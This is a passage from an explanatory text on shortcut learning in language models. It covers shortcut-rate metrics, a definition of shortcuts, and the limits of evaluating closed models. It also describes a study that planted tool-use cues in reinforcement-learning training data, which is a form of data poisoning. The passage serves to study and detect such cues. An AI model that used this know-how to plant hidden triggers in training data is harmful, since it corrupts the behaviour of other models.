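| A hidden intermediate number | 99.7 | 0.3 | 99.3 | 86.0 |
| A combination of results near the answer | 100.0 | 1.0 | 79.7 | 99.7 |
| A combination of results weighted by position | 100.0 | 14.7 | 69.7 | 97.0 |

The shortcut rate measures how often a model's answers match the signal, which accuracy alone cannot show. In the third row, the model that saw the signal got 99% of the items wrong, but only about 80% of its answers matched the signal. The other errors must have a different explanation.

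The shortcut rate is less informative on a test with only two possible answers. If the cue always points to the wrong answer, every error counts as following the cue. In the "masterpiece" example, the shortcut rate on the misleading reviews would be 56% when the demonstrations contain the cue. Under the simple model, the classifier followed the word on only 50% of those reviews, and the other six percentage points are ordinary mistakes.

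Both versions had the same architecture and learned from the same calculations, so the difference between them must come from the text available to each. But hiding the surrounding text removed other information along with the signal. Breaking the link in the training data while leaving all the text visible would better isolate the signal's effect.

Yang and colleagues also explain why a model can learn such a rule in training instead of the intended one. They define a shortcut as a rule that fits every training example and has a shorter description than the intended rule. Suppose a model must recognise strings of one or more 0s followed by equally many 1s, and its training data include every string of up to four characters. Only "01" and "0011" qualify, and a list of these two can have a shorter description than the general pattern. The list fits all the training data but wrongly excludes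 "000111".

A model may not learn a cue planted in its training data. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) trained agents by reinforcement learning on factual questions and mathematics problems, with search and Python as tools. When the factual training questions contained a tag suggesting web search, adding the tag to mathematics problems led to many unnecessary searches, and the study's measure of them rose by 39.2 on GSM8K. Tags suggesting code, planted in the mathematics training problems in the same proportion, barely increased unnecessary use of Python on factual questions (changes ranged from −0.3 to 3.8). A failed attempt to plant one cue is therefore weak evidence that a model won't learn others.

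### What stays unknown in a closed model

If a model is available only through its provider's server, an evaluator can do the first five steps but not the sixth. The provider may also add instructions that the evaluator can't see, so a prompt that looks neutral may not be. If the same errors persist across many templates that contain no demonstrations, a stored rule is the most likely explanation, but the evaluator can't tell whether pre-training or later tuning produced it.

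Step 5 has limits too. Fresh items show that a model doesn't need to remember the test to make a certain kind of error, as in the experiments with newly written NLI items. They don't show which training data the model learned the rule from. Without access to the training data, the evaluator also can't rule out that memory also raised the score on the old items.

An evaluator cannot fully recover the link between cue and label in the training data from the model's answers. In the earlier example, "not" appeared in 30% of contradictions and 10% of other hypotheses, and the rest of the item made contradiction 50% likely. The model would give the same probabilities with and without "not" if the word appeared in 60% of contradictions and 28% of other hypotheses, and the rest of the item made contradiction 58% likely. The log-odds shift is 1.35 in both cases, so the evaluator can measure how strongly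 the cue influences the model but not what its answer should be without that influence. Matton and colleagues use text probabilities to fill this gap, but these are a sound guide only if they accurately reflect the training data and the edits change only the cue.
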